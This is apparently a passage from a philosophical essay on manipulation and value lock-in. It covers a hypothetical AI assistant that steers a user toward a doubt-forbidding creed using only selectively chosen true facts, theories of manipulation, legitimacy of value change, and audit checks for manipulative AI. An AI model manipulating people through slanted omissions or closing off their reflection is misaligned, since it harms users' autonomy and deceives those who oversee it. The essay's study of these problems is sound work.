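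An experiment suggests that selected facts can be as persuasive as lies. For *Falsehoods offer no persuasive advantage over selective facts*, researchers had language models write articles for or against their subject, using selected facts, exaggerations or inventions. Lying had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than the effect of true statements chosen from mainstream news. By contrast, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that an AI limited to accurate claims was much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. One likely reason is that there are plenty of facts on both sides of most news subjects, but few in favour of a false conspiracy theory.

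A creed about how to live is probably more like the news subjects. The assistant can tell the user about people whose doubts ended their marriages and leave out people whose doubts got them out of miserable ones. The user could then come to think doubt is wicked without believing anything false about any of these people.

The table shows whether this counts as manipulation under each account, first if he doesn't know how the assistant chooses, and then if the company explained it to him at the start.

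| Account | He doesn't know | The company told him |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Depends on whose standards count | Depends on whose standards count |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes |
| Disrespect for reflective choice (Sunstein) | Probably | Probably |

On most of these accounts, truthful influence can still be manipulative. The articles about calories were presumably accurate, but Susser and colleagues still think the friends who posted them were manipulating him. They would object much less if the company had been open, but openness may not protect people very well. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who never planned to have children. As she nears 30, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and does her best to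 ignore them, but she begins to have doubts anyway.

On Noggle's account, a company of sincere believers might not be manipulating the user, since by its own standards it has led him to the truth. But Noggle also thought people's attention could be faulty if they focused too much on something less relevant. So critics can object without first showing that the creed is false, because the user has spent two years attending to one side.

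Klenk's account seems to fit the assistant best, because the assistant chose each statement for its effect and kept to true ones only because someone required that, perhaps to satisfy a regulator. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can work as well as a good one. But choosing reasons for their effect isn't always wrong. A maths teacher whose pupil loves football might explain probability with penalty kicks because he will listen to that. She would also be pleased if he found a mistake in her example, whereas the assistant would never show the user a fact that might lead him away from the creed. A persuader's omissions, and the reasons for them, can matter more than whether they picked the most effective thing to say.

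Any assistant has to leave out nearly everything, as the company might reply, but that doesn't excuse every omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the analogy of a man on a packed underground train who can't help bumping into people but still has no right to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

On Sunstein's account, it matters what the assistant is leading the user towards. It was steering him towards a creed that would stop him reflecting, which is hard to describe as respecting his capacity to reflect. One could still argue that the assistant engaged his reflection, since he may have thought hard about every message. Using the same methods to sell him a sofa would be less serious.

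Some researchers have proposed that honesty should require more than truthfulness. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes a broad standard under which an AI also must not use true statements to mislead, and should be generally informative. This standard would rule out the 20 facts about the founder. It is harder to apply to the stories about doubters, because they mislead the user mainly about how to live, and people disagree about whether that is a matter of fact.

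Perhaps nobody at the company intended this, and the assistant merely learned which messages kept him subscribing. Philosophers who think manipulation requires intent would not call this manipulation, though some speak of "manipulation-like" influence. On Klenk's account, it can still be manipulation if the system works without regard to reasons. Whichever term is used, the user is just as unable to reconsider.

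### Legitimate value change

We can't judge an influence by whether it served a person's goals if it changed those goals. The AI safety forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes this as an unsolved problem in building AI that gives people good advice without manipulating them.

The researcher Nora Ammann avoids the problem by calling a change in someone's values legitimate or illegitimate based only on how it came about, much as a bad president can be legitimate if the election was fair. In one of her examples, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and comes to love jazz. Elsa comes to love it because she has joined a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members feel the same. Jazz is harmless, and both now value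 it equally, so any objection to what happened to Elsa must be about the process.

Ammann thinks the important difference is how far each person directed the change, including whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel, for example, could have gone home at any point. Some cases are unclear, such as Ammann's example of Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system shows one video after another.

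Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that people can direct changes in their own values, despite a puzzle about how. If Daniel's new values follow from his old ones, he has only worked out what he already cared about, but if they don't, nothing he valued before could have led him to them, so the change wasn't his doing. Callard's answer is that the value he is trying to acquire can guide him before he fully grasps it. He goes to the second concert for the sake of an appreciation he doesn't yet have. That seems right, and people often come to love difficult books this way.

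By this test, the truthful assistant acted illegitimately. The user couldn't redirect the change because he didn't know it was happening, and by the time he might have noticed, he believed it was a sin to want to redirect it. Even an assistant that openly tried to convert him would partly fail the test if it left him unable to turn back. So the test gives a reason to object to the creed's ban on doubt, whatever one thinks of the rest of it.

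The test has drawbacks. It needs some adjustment before it can apply to parents, because small children can't direct the formation of their first values. An antidepressant can change what a patient wants without her steering the process, though she can usually stop taking it. Ammann accepts that pressing a button to make everyone in the world peaceful would be illegitimate unless people could back out, but some readers will think that a world without war matters more than a fair procedure. The obvious reply is that people who impose values on others have often been wrong about what everyone should value. Ammann offers the test as a starting point and doesn't claim that it covers everything.

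The test also can't require an AI to leave people's values alone. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out that even asking people what they prefer can shape the answer. They argue that AI should influence people's preferences only in ways that meet several conditions, including that people endorse the results on reflection.

### Why later approval can prove nothing

People often defend an influence by pointing out that the person is glad of it, and sometimes this is good evidence that the influence was fair. Suppose 90% of people approve afterwards when they were persuaded fairly, but only 30% when they were tricked. Learning that someone approves then triples the odds that they were persuaded fairly rather than tricked.

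Approval counts in the persuader's favor only because people who have been tricked can still resent the trick. Suppose the trick includes a creed that forbids doubt, and 99% of its victims approve. If approval is slightly more common after the trick than after fair persuasion, it is very weak evidence against the persuader.

A company that judged its assistants by users' approval could do harm without meaning to. If it tested two assistants and kept the one with more grateful users, it would choose the one that closed users' minds, because 99% of that assistant's users would be grateful, compared with 90% of the other's.

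Approval can be misleading in ordinary life too. Kanwal and Tran describe research showing that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was initially weak. Daniel would probably be somewhat pleased with whatever music he had spent those weeks on.

The earlier self's refusal can't settle the matter either, since people may also refuse changes that would have been for the better.

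Under Ammann's test, a person's approval of a change in their values is evidence against manipulation only if the process left them able to object. Daniel could have decided that jazz was dull and told his friend so, so his gratitude is evidence, but the user's is not, because his creed would have made him grateful whatever the assistant had done to him.

### What could an observer check?

An outsider can't see whether an influence bypassed someone's reason, so Klenk argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) that bypassing reason is a poor standard for designers. Several other features of an influence are easier to observe.

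*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats it as a sign of manipulation if an AI's stated purpose is to help or inform while its hidden purpose is to sell something or keep the user talking. An auditor with access to the company's instructions to the AI, and to what it rewarded the AI for in training, could compare them with what the company tells users. This comparison wouldn't catch open pressure, or an assistant that had come to promote a creed by accident.

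An auditor could also test whether the AI is indifferent to reasons by giving it pairs of arguments, one good and one bad, that it predicts will be equally persuasive. If it picks the bad one half the time, the quality of the reasons makes no difference to it.

Omissions are harder to find, because they don't appear in any message. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Someone who read the truthful assistant's messages one at a time might well conclude that each was rational persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, but any check that looked only at single messages would have the same difficulty. An auditor would have to compare what the assistant said with what it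 could have said, or pose as two users with opposite leanings and see whether it told both the same facts.

The timing of an AI's messages can show whether it exploits a person's weaknesses. If it sends a man messages about a creed mostly late at night or after he quarrels with his wife, that timing needs an explanation.

The most useful check for closed values is whether the user can still change course. An auditor could ask the assistant for the best case against the creed, or tell it to drop the subject for a month, and see what happens. She could also search the assistant's messages for claims that doubt is shameful or that critics are corrupt. These would be visible long before the user had fully accepted them.

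None of these signs is conclusive alone, since people planning a surprise party hide their aims without manipulating anyone. Cohen argues in his 2025 book that manipulation has no exact definition and that influences only resemble clear cases of it to varying degrees. If he is right, an auditor shouldn't expect a sharp line and may have to decide which signs matter most. An assistant that hides its aim but argues well against the creed when asked may damage value reflection less than one that announces its aim but refuses to make those arguments.

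## Should people be free to give up reconsidering their values?

An auditor would find no hidden aim or slanted evidence in the believer's case. She understands the procedure, nobody has pressured her into it, and she wants to lose the ability to reconsider her values. Anyone who would stop her needs a different objection, such as that this ability is worth keeping even for people who don't want it. They also have to explain why others should have a say in her decision.

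### Why keep reconsidering?

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of open discussion, John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion because it is false assumes that they can't be mistaken. His example was the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, one of the most thoughtful rulers in history, who authorised the persecution of Christians because he sincerely thought they would break society apart. Mill suggested that would-be persecutors ask themselves whether they were wiser than Marcus Aurelius. He added that when nobody may challenge a true opinion, people forget the reasons for it and end up just repeating the words.

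Mill was writing about censors, but much of his argument also applies to someone who silences her own future doubts. People may act on an opinion without being infallible, as judges do when they send someone to prison on less than certainty. Mill's condition was that critics have had every chance to refute the opinion and have failed. The believer might meet this condition on the day of her procedure, if she has listened to critics for years, but she couldn't meet it twenty years later, when she would have disregarded every argument made since.

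Past changes in moral opinion seem to support Mill. If a Bristol merchant in 1750 could have made his values permanent, he would probably have kept his approval of the slave trade along with his love for his children, and been equally sure of both. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that prevailing views on slavery, democracy and women, among other subjects, have improved over the last few hundred years.

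They also warn against reading too much into this. Modern people judge the past by modern values, so history naturally seems to have been heading towards them. If Germany had won the Second World War, people today might hold much more authoritarian values and see them as progress. And some things have got worse by many people's standards. Factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year.

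If moral opinion has mostly changed by accident, we have less reason to trust the changes that reflection would bring. But our current values would then be mostly accidental too, so we would also have little reason to make them permanent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that many past reforms came about because the victims protested, went on strike and argued their case. Chickens can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. People may therefore notice the remaining mistakes only if they look for them.

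Even someone who is fairly confident in their values is probably wrong about some of them. Suppose a society holds 20 moral convictions, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is about 36%, so if the society made them all permanent, it would more likely than not make at least one mistake permanent.

### Lasting power and value lock-in

One woman with an unshakeable creed affects fairly few people, and only until she dies. The stakes are much higher if the people who close their minds also run the world. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define "global value lock-in" in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) as an event with these features:

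- Before it, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values.
- After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside that set.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by what will probably happen, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord had defined it by whether key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. They avoid Ord's version because it is often hard to say what someone is able to do, especially someone created to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own version has a drawback. It treats a society that gave up value reflection by rashly fixing its first guess the same as one that has thought for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind, but is still willing to.

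Closing a ruler's mind does more damage the longer he rules. Suppose an open-minded ruler holds a mistaken value and has a 1% chance each year of noticing the mistake. In a 20-year reign he has an 18% chance of correcting it, so closing his mind at the start would make only a modest difference, and his successor might do better anyway. In a 1,000-year reign he would almost certainly correct it, but if he had closed his mind at the start, his subjects would live with the mistake throughout.

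Such a reign might become possible. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. A ruler could gain permanent control in stages. MacAskill describes a government that can stay in power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40.

It is unclear how often regimes have changed their values because a ruler died. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), adds that firms, cities and nations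 can outlive any human and yet often change their values. This is a good reply to the claim that immortality alone would cause lock-in, but it is less reassuring about an immortal ruler who had also undergone the believer's procedure.

#### The long reflection

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposes a "long reflection". Once humanity was safe from catastrophe, it would debate what a good society is, perhaps for many centuries, before doing anything irreversible such as fixing its values or settling other stars. If civilisation could last a million years, waiting 500 years would take only 0.05% of that time. Bostrom and Shulman also want the long-term future to depend on the outcome of careful reflection.

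Hanson, reviewing the book, doubts that deliberation has done much to change people's values so far. He also thinks the plan could cause the lock-in it aims to prevent. During the debate, somebody would have to stop faster-growing or better-armed societies from taking over, and a central power strong enough to do that could impose its own values. MacAskill accepts part of this problem, the need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in, and calls it the "lock-in paradox". Hanson's objection is strong if the long reflection needs something like a world government, but much weaker if a government or a person is only putting off an irreversible step.

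#### Fixing good values

Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to make some things, such as basic human rights, last for a very long time. Most people would probably agree, and many would be glad if nobody could ever again be talked into supporting slavery or genocide.

Germany's 1949 constitution shows one way to protect a right while leaving people free to reconsider their values. It forbids parliament to amend the guarantee of human dignity, but a German who thinks this ban is a mistake may still say so and try to persuade others.

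Making people's belief in a constitution permanent could protect it better than law alone, since a constitution does little once most people have stopped believing in it. But this would also make the errors in their beliefs permanent. If the French revolutionaries of 1789 had been able to implant their understanding of the rights of man in everyone's descendants, women might still not have the vote. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that institutions could resist all pressure to change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting and moral reflection.

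### How reliable is reflection?

The case for protecting reflection is weaker if reflection doesn't improve people's values. Kornblith argues in *Epistemic Justification and Reflection* that philosophers generally trust reflection too much. He observes that it can easily leave people satisfied with unreasonable beliefs, forming a "protective bubble" around them. For example, a woman who goes over the reasons for her creed every night may only be getting better at defending it.

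*On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) describes the psychological evidence that Kornblith and another philosopher, John Doris, rely on. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared identical stockings laid out in a row. They picked the stockings at the right-hand end about four times as often as those at the left, and explained their choices by the knit or the workmanship.

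Moral judgements can go wrong in similar ways. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When the same outcome was described as 400 people dying, only 22% did. Hardly anyone would give the wording as their reason, so people wouldn't find the error by examining their reasons.

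Ambardekar replies that this evidence is about people reflecting alone. Someone who reflects with others has to answer objections she would not have thought of, and a friend who heard the disease problem in the other wording might notice the wording's effect. This is a good but limited reply, and Ambardekar doesn't claim to have shown that reflection is reliable overall. It also depends on who the others are, since a study group in which everyone holds the same creed may only reinforce its members' shared beliefs.

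Reconsidering a moral question can improve a person's chance of living by the right answer. Suppose a woman has a 60% chance of getting the answer right each time she thinks hard about the question. If she makes her first answer permanent, her chance stays at 60%. If she returns to the question 25 times and goes with the answer she reaches most often, it rises to about 85%. This increase depends on her errors being independent. If the same bias misleads her every time, she gains nothing, and if she has only a 40% chance of being right each time, she would do better to stop after the first attempt.

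So the evidence should make people modest about reflection, but it is an odd reason to close one's mind. A believer who can't trust her own thinking also can't trust the thinking that led her to the procedure.

#### Would reflection bring people to agree?

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a long reflection would end in agreement, as its supporters often hope. They compare people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are still close together, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after 100 miles. Even two people who came to believe that only happiness matters would still have to agree on what happiness is and which kinds of mind produce the most of it.

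Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trouble whether or not there are moral facts. If there are none, nothing in particular would draw people with different starting points to the same view. If there are some, the truth may look so alien that people decline to act on it. In their example, someone buying a birthday present for a partner suspects that after countless years of reflection they would see no reason to put their partner's interests before a stranger's, but they might well buy the present anyway.

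This weakens the case for the long reflection as a way of finding one plan for everybody. It has much less effect on the case for keeping one's own mind open, because a woman who finds she has been treating her son unfairly has learned something even if the rest of the world disagrees with her. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargains between people with different values, such as one person agreeing to recycle if another stops littering. People who have stopped reconsidering their values could make such bargains too, unless those values forbade dealing with outsiders.

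### Commitment and faith

Some of the best things in life involve not reconsidering. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought people have "ground projects", commitments that give them a reason to go on living. He objected to moral theories that require people to set these aside whenever a calculation comes out against them, because this would cut people off from their own convictions and so attack their integrity. In his best-known example, a man can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams says the man has had "one thought too many" if he saves her partly because he has worked out that morality permits it.

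This is persuasive about how to treat a wife, and it would be a mistake to defend value reflection by telling people to keep their marriages under review. But Williams's husband can be devoted to his wife and still be able to reconsider. He can save her without a second thought and still leave her ten years later if he discovers that she has been poisoning him.

#### Faith without more evidence

The philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out when it makes sense to stop looking for evidence. On her account, someone who acts on faith takes a risk on a claim without first looking for more evidence, and goes through with it even if some counter-evidence turns up. *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence* (Buchak 2017) gives the example of Mary, who is choosing a business partner. Partnering with Andy would be worth 9 to her if he is honest and −1 if he is a fraud, while partnering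 with Bob would be worth 7 for certain. Investigators will soon report on whether Andy has committed fraud. Mary is 90% sure he is innocent, and she would still be about 83% sure if the report went against him.

Choosing Andy now is worth 8 by ordinary expected utility. Mary would choose him even after a bad report, so she loses nothing by ignoring the report or by waiting for it, as we would expect from Good's theorem.

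The result changes if Mary gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as cautious people do. In Buchak's example, she starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of her chance of doing at least that well:

- Commit to Andy: −1 + 0.9² × 10 = 7.1
- Wait for the report: −1 + 0.92² × 8 + 0.8² × 2 ≈ 7.05
- Choose Bob: 7

Now a bad report would make Mary switch to Bob, even though Andy would probably be innocent. She does slightly better by committing in advance, because that protects her from misleading evidence. Not everyone agrees that weighing risks this way is rational. If it is, Buchak's reasoning applies to many long projects, such as a marriage or a doctorate, where discouraging evidence is almost certain to turn up even if the project is good.

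This kind of faith is rational for Mary only if she already has good evidence of Andy's honesty, further evidence is unlikely to settle the matter, and she either dislikes risk or would lose something by waiting. Buchak thinks Mary should end the partnership if she comes across conclusive proof of fraud.

The believer's faith differs from Mary's because the believer has arranged that nothing could ever count as proof against it. Mary lowers her confidence in Andy when the report comes in but keeps working with him. Her commitment governs what she does, but she still judges the evidence honestly. Buchak adds that, on some views of belief, the same reasoning would justify holding on to a belief as well as a plan, though even that belief should give way to proof that it is false.

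Buchak's *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (2012) also rejects the idea that faith means acting as if one were certain. Someone who acted as if he were certain that God exists should accept a bet that would cost him a million dollars if God doesn't exist and win him a penny if God does. Buchak doubts that any religion would require this of the faithful. The believer would have no reason to refuse the bet after her procedure.

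#### Religious freedom

The believer could reply that philosophers and officials should not decide what her faith is worth. A free country lets a woman enter an enclosed convent, give away her property and promise lifelong obedience. The believer thinks losing her faith would be the worst thing that could happen to her, and she has watched her brother lose his. It seems arbitrary to let her guard against that loss with prayer and seclusion but not with medicine.

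This is a strong argument against any ban that singles out religious people or assumes their faith is a mistake. But a nun can still doubt, and the Catholic Church plans for this. Its law requires at least three years of temporary vows before permanent ones, and the Church can release a nun even after those. Religious freedom also includes the freedom to leave a religion, and the believer's choice would permanently take away her ability to do so.

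### Binding an action, a value or the power to review

People have good reasons to restrict their own future choices. The philosopher Jon Elster made Homer's Ulysses the standard example. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. He could predict that the song would distort his judgement, and he knew the effect would pass once the ship was out of earshot.

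Pettigrew compares Fernando's irrevocable pension gift to a harder case from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

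Parfit thought the wife might reasonably feel that she had made her promise to the young man, and that the older one couldn't release her from it. But the young man may not be the better judge. Ulysses could be confident that he would be wrong while the song lasted, whereas a man who changes his mind at fifty may have become greedy or may have learned something about land reform. Elster later pointed out that constitutions, which people often compare to Ulysses's ropes, are mostly ways for some people to bind others. If Parfit is right that the older man is almost another person, the young Russian is also binding someone else.

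But the older Russian, like Fernando, has lost control only of his property and can still think he was foolish. The believer gives up something else, so it helps to distinguish the things a person can make permanent.

| What the person fixes | Example | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An action | Ulysses at the mast, the Russian's gift of land | Regret it, and want something different |
| A value | A treatment that keeps a man in love with his wife for as long as he takes it | Ask whether he should still love her, and stop the treatment |
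| The power to review | The believer's procedure | Live by the creed, but not question it |

Most of the benefits that Bostrom and Shulman expect from stable commitments require binding only people's actions. A patient investor can lock her savings away until she retires, and a drinker can take a drug that makes alcohol sickening. Bostrom and Shulman also describe "treaty bots", AI systems that two rival states could build together to enforce an agreement. Each government could still think it had got a bad deal.

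Fixing a value in place would help where committing to an action isn't enough. A couple can sign a contract about money, but a contract can't ensure that they go on loving each other. Bostrom and Shulman also mention changing a mind to give it greater virtues or to help it withstand adversity. If someone found it hard to be patient with a disabled child, both of them might be very glad of such a treatment.

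Giving up the ability to reconsider one's values could still be a mistake. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician, then lost all interest and took up physics. If she had taken a treatment at eighteen that fixed her love of music, she would have been a contented musician and never known what she had missed. But if she had still been able to reconsider the treatment, a friend who thought she had a talent for physics could have suggested that she stop it for a month.

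It is hard to find a benefit that requires giving up the power to reconsider one's values. The best candidate is protection from pressure, as when a dissident who expects the police to press her for years wants to make sure she could never give in. That is a serious reason, and it might justify a temporary treatment that kept her values in place until her release, but it would not justify one that lasted after she was safe at home and wanted to think about what she had been through.

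### Selling oneself into slavery

Mill thought people should generally be free to run their own lives, even badly, but he made an exception for someone who sells himself as a slave. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he explains that we leave people alone because their choices are evidence of what is good for them, or at least bearable. A free worker who stays in his job shows that he prefers it to leaving, but a man who has sold himself doesn't show this by staying, because he can no longer leave. He has also used his freedom to give up all future use of it, and Mill concludes that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom".

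Mill's point about evidence applies well to the believer. Before the procedure, each year she stayed in the faith was some evidence that it suited her. Afterwards, her staying would no longer be evidence, because she would stay whether or not the faith suited her.

The rest of the comparison is less exact, because a slave who changes his mind suffers every day from being unable to leave, while the believer will never want to leave. Her life is therefore more pleasant than his, but whether she is also freer depends on which of the accounts of autonomy discussed earlier one accepts.

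Mill's remedy for the slave also wouldn't work for the believer. He wanted courts to treat the slave's contract as void, which would free the slave because only other people's willingness to enforce the contract kept him enslaved. The believer's procedure takes effect without anyone enforcing it, so a government that wanted to protect her would have to stop her beforehand. That is a much greater interference than declining to enforce a contract, and Mill's argument doesn't clearly support it.

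Some libertarians reject even Mill's exception. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. He has a point, because people often make choices that can end their freedom, such as taking up a sport that may kill them. But a mountaineer only risks his freedom for the sake of the climb and wants to keep it, while the slave and the believer agree to give it up.

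Mill suspected that his reasoning applied well beyond slavery. He doubted that any commitment, except perhaps one about money, should leave people no freedom to withdraw, and he quoted the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that commitments involving personal relations or services should be legally binding only for a limited time. A government that applied Humboldt's rule to the believer might allow a treatment that wore off after five years. She would probably object that this defeated the purpose, since it would expose her every five years to the doubt she fears. But it would be worth her finding out if her faith couldn't survive a few weeks of ordinary thinking.

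### What should the believer be allowed to do?

Political philosophers would answer this in different ways, depending on what they think a government is for.

Many liberals think that the state should not take sides between ways of life or protect competent adults from themselves. They would let the believer go ahead if they were satisfied that her consent was real. Mill's example of an unsafe bridge suggests how far they might go in checking. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think. The believer's fear of losing her faith doesn't make her delirious, and she has thought carefully about her decision.

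A liberal state would also have to protect the believer's right to leave her church, even if she never used it. The liberal philosopher John Rawls remarked that when Saul of Tarsus became Paul the Apostle, his rights as a citizen would not have changed. If the procedure later became reversible and the believer somehow came to want it reversed, no contract with her church could stop her.

Liberals disagree about this. Rawls also thought that citizens have a basic interest in being able to form and revise their idea of a good life, and a liberal who values freedom for the sake of that ability has a reason not to let people give it up. Letting them do so would be like letting them sell their votes, which most democracies forbid even when the seller is willing.

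Perfectionists think the state may promote good ways of living. One of them, Joseph Raz, thought an autonomous life was an important part of a good life, at least in modern societies. A perfectionist of his kind would see the procedure as a loss even if the creed were harmless. But Raz was also reluctant to use force against choices that hurt nobody, since force reduces autonomy too. He might have wanted the state to keep the procedure out of public hospitals and fund alternatives, such as counselling for people afraid of losing their faith, but not to imprison anyone.

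Other perfectionists value holiness or truth more than autonomy. They would allow the procedure for a true creed and forbid it for a false one. This seems to be the worst answer, because officials would have to decide which creed was true, and even good officials could get it wrong. Christians were persecuted even under Marcus Aurelius, who was a better ruler than most.

People who follow Mill's harm principle would leave the believer alone if her choice affected only herself, but restrict her if it endangered other people. Mill thought that drunkenness was normally a man's own affair, but that the law could punish it if he had already been convicted of violence while drunk. He would also have made a father who neglected his children support them. By the same reasoning, the believer could give up reconsidering her own values but could not prevent her daughter from reconsidering hers. She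 might also have to give up a post as a judge if her creed told her which witnesses to believe.

This principle also allows the law to treat the seller differently from the buyer. Mill thought people should be free to advise others to do anything that is permitted, but he was unsure whether this freedom extended to those who make a living from encouraging it. He saw some force in the case for letting people gamble at home while closing public gambling houses, but did not settle the question. A company that sold unshakeable conviction would have a strong incentive to make customers afraid of doubt, and there would be no dissatisfied customers to warn others. That seems a good reason to restrict the company, even if one thinks the buyer should be left free.

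The procedure can also harm others when many people have it. If a few hundred do, their neighbours may hardly notice, but once it becomes a test of loyalty, as it did in the imaginary party, the decision to have it is hard to call private. Someone could consistently allow one believer to have the procedure and restrict it once it started to spread in this way.

Digital minds would make the numbers problem far worse. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either give up one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They add that even informed consent may not be enough protection when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself enormously many times. If the believer is a digital mind, she might make a million copies of herself, all as certain as she is and wanting a vote. Because of her decision about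 her own mind, the copies could then outvote her neighbours in every election.

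## What safeguards have been proposed, and would they work?

Most people would never choose the believer's procedure, but they could end up like her by mistake or because someone else wanted them to. Bostrom and Shulman list some possible protections, including stricter standards for consent, limits on contact with extremely persuasive AI, and letting an earlier copy of a digital mind veto changes to a later one. Other writers have proposed honest AI, tools that help people reflect, and a way to separate people's thinking from their struggles for money and power. Researchers have begun to test the simplest of these ideas, mainly by warning people about chatbots and by having AI ask people about their views.

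### Consent to a change of mind

A list of side effects would not have helped the lawyer who paid for a treatment to make her love her work and then didn't want to reverse it. Under a better procedure, she would learn how many earlier customers had planned to stop the treatment and how many did, and she could talk to their spouses. She might also have to wait six months, so that she wouldn't decide because of one bad week at work.

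It would also help if the treatment wore off. If each dose lasted three months and the lawyer had to spend a month without it before taking another, she would make each decision with something like her original feelings. The Dutch patient's doctors likewise switched off his stimulator before asking what he wanted. This check is imperfect because the lawyer would remember being happy and might by then have a mortgage she could afford only as a partner.

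Taking small steps can go wrong if people compare each step only with the last. A man who rates his religious devotion at 20 out of 100 might refuse any treatment that would raise it by more than 10. If he keeps accepting 10-point increases, judging each by his new standards, he reaches 100 after eight treatments, although at the start he would have refused to go past 30. A clinic could prevent this by measuring every step from his original rating.

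Better consent protects people from their own poor predictions, but it does little about the other ways values become closed. The user of the AI assistant didn't know there was anything to consent to, and the child was too young. An ambitious party member would wait the six months and sign whatever was required. The believer would also pass every check, and would object only if the treatment wore off. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that someone could engineer consent, for example by building a digital mind that always gives it.

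### Asking an earlier self

A digital mind could save a copy of itself before a change. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the saved copy could later review the effects and approve or veto the change. For example, a digital engineer might edit herself to care less about her friends' opinions. A year later, someone would start the copy, show it how she had lived since, and ask it whether to keep the edit.

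Letting copies of minds saved before editing veto the edits gets round the problem that people with closed minds are usually happy that way. Suppose that out of 100 edits, 80 improve a life and 20 damage it, but all 100 leave the person content. Asking the edited minds is useless because they all approve, but the saved copies don't share their contentment. If the copies veto 14 of the 20 harmful edits (70%) and mistakenly veto 8 of the 80 good ones (10%), 78 edits go ahead, and only 6 of those are harmful.

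The copy needs honest information, but the edited engineer may not want to provide it. She knows the copy's weaknesses better than anyone and could test arguments on other copies until one worked. A third party would therefore have to keep the copy and choose what it sees. The copy also has a stake in the result if it would replace her after a veto, because vetoing would give it a life and erase a year of hers. It would be fairer to let the copy go on living regardless of its decision.

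Earlier values can also be worse than later ones. If a slave trader's saved copy could veto every change of heart, it would preserve his mistake just as effectively as the believer's procedure would. Limiting the veto to direct edits would leave the mind free to change through argument and experience. But after several edits, someone would still have to choose which copy to ask. The latest copy might judge by values that earlier edits had already altered, while the oldest might be forty years out of date.

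Even with these rules, the believer's copy would probably approve of her procedure, because the copy is the same woman who asked for it. It might hesitate if it saw something she had not expected, such as how calmly she dismissed her brother when he came to her for help after the procedure.

Humans can leave instructions, though they can't save copies of themselves. Some people with bipolar disorder write down, while they are well, how they want doctors to treat them when they are manic. A woman about to have a treatment that might change her values could record a video about what she hopes for and what would alarm her, and name two friends to watch it with her a year later. Friends are a weaker check than a saved copy, because they change too and may have their own reasons to dislike who she has become. But they might well see something she had missed, as the carers of Parkinson's patients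 did.

### Do warnings work?

Researchers have tested several ways to make people more wary of persuasive chatbots. The simplest is to label AI-written text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read a message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and others saw no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how much the message persuaded them.

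*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, reports more mixed results. In one experiment, people found the same arguments less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them. In another, disclosure made little difference when the message suited the reader's personality.

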